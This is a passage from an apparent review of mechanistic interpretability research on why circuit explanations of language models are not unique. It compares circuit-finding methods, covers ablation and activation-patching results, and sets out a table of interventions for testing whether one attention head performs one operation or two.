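The 27.1% in the last row is probably the fairest measure of disagreement about location, since a circuit with 10 connections and one with 10,000 will produce different descriptions. It is lower than the 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the searches do find something, but it is still far too high for an audit. However, the statements describe only where a behaviour takes place and how many components take part. A statement about what the circuit does, such as that it copies the name that appears once, might be more stable, but Mahale didn't test one. The results also come from one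 small model and one task.

A regulator could make filings reproducible by prescribing every setting, but those settings could still lead every analyst to the same wrong circuit.

### What could narrow the choice

One reply is that we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that if the goal is only to predict or control a model's behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well. They read the dispute over the subspace illusion as partly a disagreement about this goal. The transfer tests by Bayat Makou and colleagues are the best evidence that different circuits can serve it equally well.

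This reply doesn't help someone who wants to remove one function of a shared head. Two circuits can give the same answers on every normal input even though only one of them uses that head. The researcher's choice of circuit then determines what to ablate and which side effects to expect.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation for their small networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. Minimality can't decide between Yavuz's disjoint subsets, because no smaller part of either subset could change the answer. In Mahale's study, holding circuit size fixed reduced disagreement considerably but didn't remove it.

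Checking whether methods agree has been more successful. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG and found that the resulting circuits overlapped by 0.28 to 0.60. The two methods mostly agreed that the connections found in all five conditions were important, but EAP-IG gave low ranks to most of those that ACDC had found in only one. The connections found in all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy. Adding those found in at least three conditions closed nearly all of this gap in the four larger models. Repeating the search can therefore help separate stable connections from accidental ones, though the resulting circuit is less minimal.

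An intervention that was not used to find an explanation can also rule it out. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B by zero-ablating them on questions about capital cities. Ablating this group reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 27%, while ablating random neurons had no effect, and the result held on new questions. But replacing the group's activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same activations on every question. This rules out the explanation that the neurons carry the name of the capital, which the ablation results alone would have allowed.

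None of these studies has tested how many explanations from a full list of survivors a new set of interventions would rule out. The two readings of h₁ and h₂ suggest that this could work well if researchers choose interventions for which the rival explanations predict different results. Méloux and colleagues also suggest the stricter standard that an explanation must account for all of a network's internal states and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. They didn't test whether this would leave only one explanation.

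### One operation used twice, or two operations

Two explanations matter most for the head that runs at both "Alice" and "Bob". The head may perform one operation at both names, such as fetching a country, or two different operations that happen to use the same weight matrices.

The head's weights are the same at both names, so the two operations could differ only in which parts of the weights the inputs at each name engage and in how later layers use the result. Testing each possibility requires a different intervention.

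| Intervention | If the head performs one operation | If it performs two |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the head's output at "Alice" to "Bob", but keep Bob's tag | The model gives Alice's country for Bob | Bob's answer stays the same or becomes incoherent |
| Ablate small parts of the head's weights at one name at a time | The same parts matter at both names | Some parts matter only at "Alice" and others only at "Bob" |
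| Find the connections that matter at "Alice" and keep only those at "Bob" | The model still answers correctly for Bob | The model fails for Bob |

When copying the output, the researcher has to adjust the binding ID, as Feng and Steinhardt did when they relabelled pairs. Otherwise, the copied output may point back to Alice. If Alice's country then appears in the answer for Bob, a shared format is the most likely explanation. If it doesn't appear, the result is less informative, because the head may do the same work at both names while later layers read only one of the results.

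Ablating parts of the weights tests what happens inside the head. The test must show a difference in both directions, as in the control task with copying and recall. If removing one part changes the answer for Bob but not for Alice, the part may still matter equally to both. The model may have a smaller logit margin for Bob, so the same effect changes only his answer. The researcher should therefore compare changes in logits rather than changed answers, ablate by the same amount at both names, and find another part that matters only for Alice.

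Keeping only the connections found at one name applies the transfer test of Bayat Makou and colleagues to positions instead of frequency bands.

None of these four studies moved an activation between positions or ablated part of a head at only one position. The position-specific masks of Bushnaq and colleagues would allow the second experiment, but researchers would also have to check that the result holds across several ways of dividing the weights.
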